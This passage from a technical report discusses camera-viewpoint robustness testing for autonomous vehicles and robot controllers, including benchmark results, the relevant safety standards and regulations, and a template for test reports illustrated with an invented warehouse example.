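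Companies have begun to publish their own measures of simulator realism. Waabi, which develops self-driving vehicles, argues that similar statistics in simulation and reality, such as the spread of speeds, don't show that a simulator can reveal specific faults. It recreates individual real drives in simulation and compares the simulated and real paths. In March 2025 it announced a realism score of 99.7% from these comparisons. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the company hopes to replace some road testing this way. Pairing drives is a good design, but the score covers only the situations in the pairs, and nobody can stage many real near-collisions to compare.

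The renderer is only one source of error. *Cam2Sim* held the speed at 20 kilometres per hour, and *NeuroNCAP* leaves out friction, suspension and control delays. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates the perception gap from this actuation gap. It proposes testing first in software, then with a real vehicle in a virtual scene, and then with virtual objects mixed into real camera images. Its experiments used a small model vehicle on simple tracks, but the same order makes sense for full-size vehicles.

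### When the camera moves on a car or a robot

Car makers mount cameras at different heights and angles, so a driving program may face a fixed change of viewpoint on every trip, in which case exposure is 100%. *VR-Drive* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of rendered test pictures for this case, and *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare several planners. The table shows the path error and, in brackets, the share of planned paths that hit something.

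| Planner | Original cameras | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | 1 m along the car's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World4Drive | 0.48 m (0.26%) | 1.06 m (1.29%) | 5.01 m (5.44%) | 7.10 m (6.40%) |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m (0.08%) | 1.46 m (0.81%) | 1.21 m (0.20%) | 1.57 m (0.41%) |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 m (0.06%) | 0.69 m (0.11%) | 0.69 m (0.14%) | 0.72 m (0.13%) |

VR-Drive was trained on renders from random camera positions, and its performance barely dropped. World4Drive failed badly, and so did the improved version that Hashimoto and colleagues built, which had an error of 6.61 metres when the camera was shifted along the length of the car.

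They then found that the main cause was the change in the cameras' positions, which their planner also receives as numbers, rather than the new pictures. When they kept the shifted pictures but gave the old numbers to the part that calculates 3D positions, the error fell to 0.51 metres. A tester who had stopped at the first result might have tried to fix this fault in the geometry by collecting more pictures.

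These are open-loop results, and path error is a weak measure of safety. AD-MLP has the lowest error in the comparison, 0.29 metres, yet it uses no camera and extrapolates from the car's own motion.

Robot controllers show similar sensitivity. In *VistaBot*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two controllers, ACT and π0, on eight simulated tasks with a single fixed camera. Average success was 83% and 84% from that camera position, but 13% to 38% when the camera moved 30 or 45 degrees around the workspace. Reconstructing the original view inside the controller raised that range to 42% to 76%. In *VersaCamVLA*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat changes in the number and position of cameras as a common obstacle to using such robots. Ordinary camera shifts lowered success in these tests, without any search for the worst angle.

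### What standards and rules ask for

Current rules ask for evidence that viewpoint tests could supply, but leave the choice of tests largely to the developer.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by, among other things, an AI system's inadequate outputs. It describes properties that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, but does not go into specific methods such as deep neural networks. Its published scope does not mention camera viewpoint or rendered test images. ISO listed the document for revision in February 2026.

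ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed. Developers who follow it identify triggering conditions, which are circumstances that lead the system into hazardous behaviour. A viewpoint that makes a detector overlook a vehicle fits this description well. Under the standard, developers may use simulation as one means of verification.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It mentions adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to cause a mistake, but not viewpoint or simulation. A failure caused by an unlucky camera angle would come under robustness. The act as adopted in 2024 doesn't apply this article directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules.

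In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define an operational design domain and show that their data represent it. The bounds that Cappi and colleagues set for their runway camera are an example of such a domain.

None of these texts appears to set a pass mark for viewpoint failures, so a developer has to justify one based on the exposure and the consequences of an error. The assessor can check that argument only if the test report contains the necessary figures.

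### What a test report should contain

The right-hand column continues the invented warehouse example.

| Item | What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | How many, how the tester chose them, and whether the classifier trained on them | Three forklifts from the site, 120 photographs of each, none in the training data |
| Range of views | The bounds and the reason for them | All sides, 8 to 34 degrees above the horizontal, 3 to 15 metres away, from the floor plan |
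| Coverage | How many views, how the tester drew them, and the largest gap | 3,000 random views per forklift, plus a grid with every direction within 5 degrees of a tested one |
| Search budget | The method, the renders, the number of starts and the exact version of the classifier | Ten CMA-ES searches of 5,000 renders per forklift, against the version in use |
| Failures confirmed on photographs | How many the tester checked, how many people could label, and how predicted successes fared | 17 of 20 failures confirmed (95% interval 62% to 97%), and 19 of 20 predicted successes |
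| Expected exposure | The share of frames and of encounters, with the source and the uncertainty | 2% of frames; 20 of 1,000 logged approaches stayed in the region throughout (95% interval 1.2% to 3.1%) |
| Not tested | Conditions, objects and parts of the system that the test left out | Night lighting, raised forks, loads that hide the cab, a camera knocked out of place, the cart's brakes |
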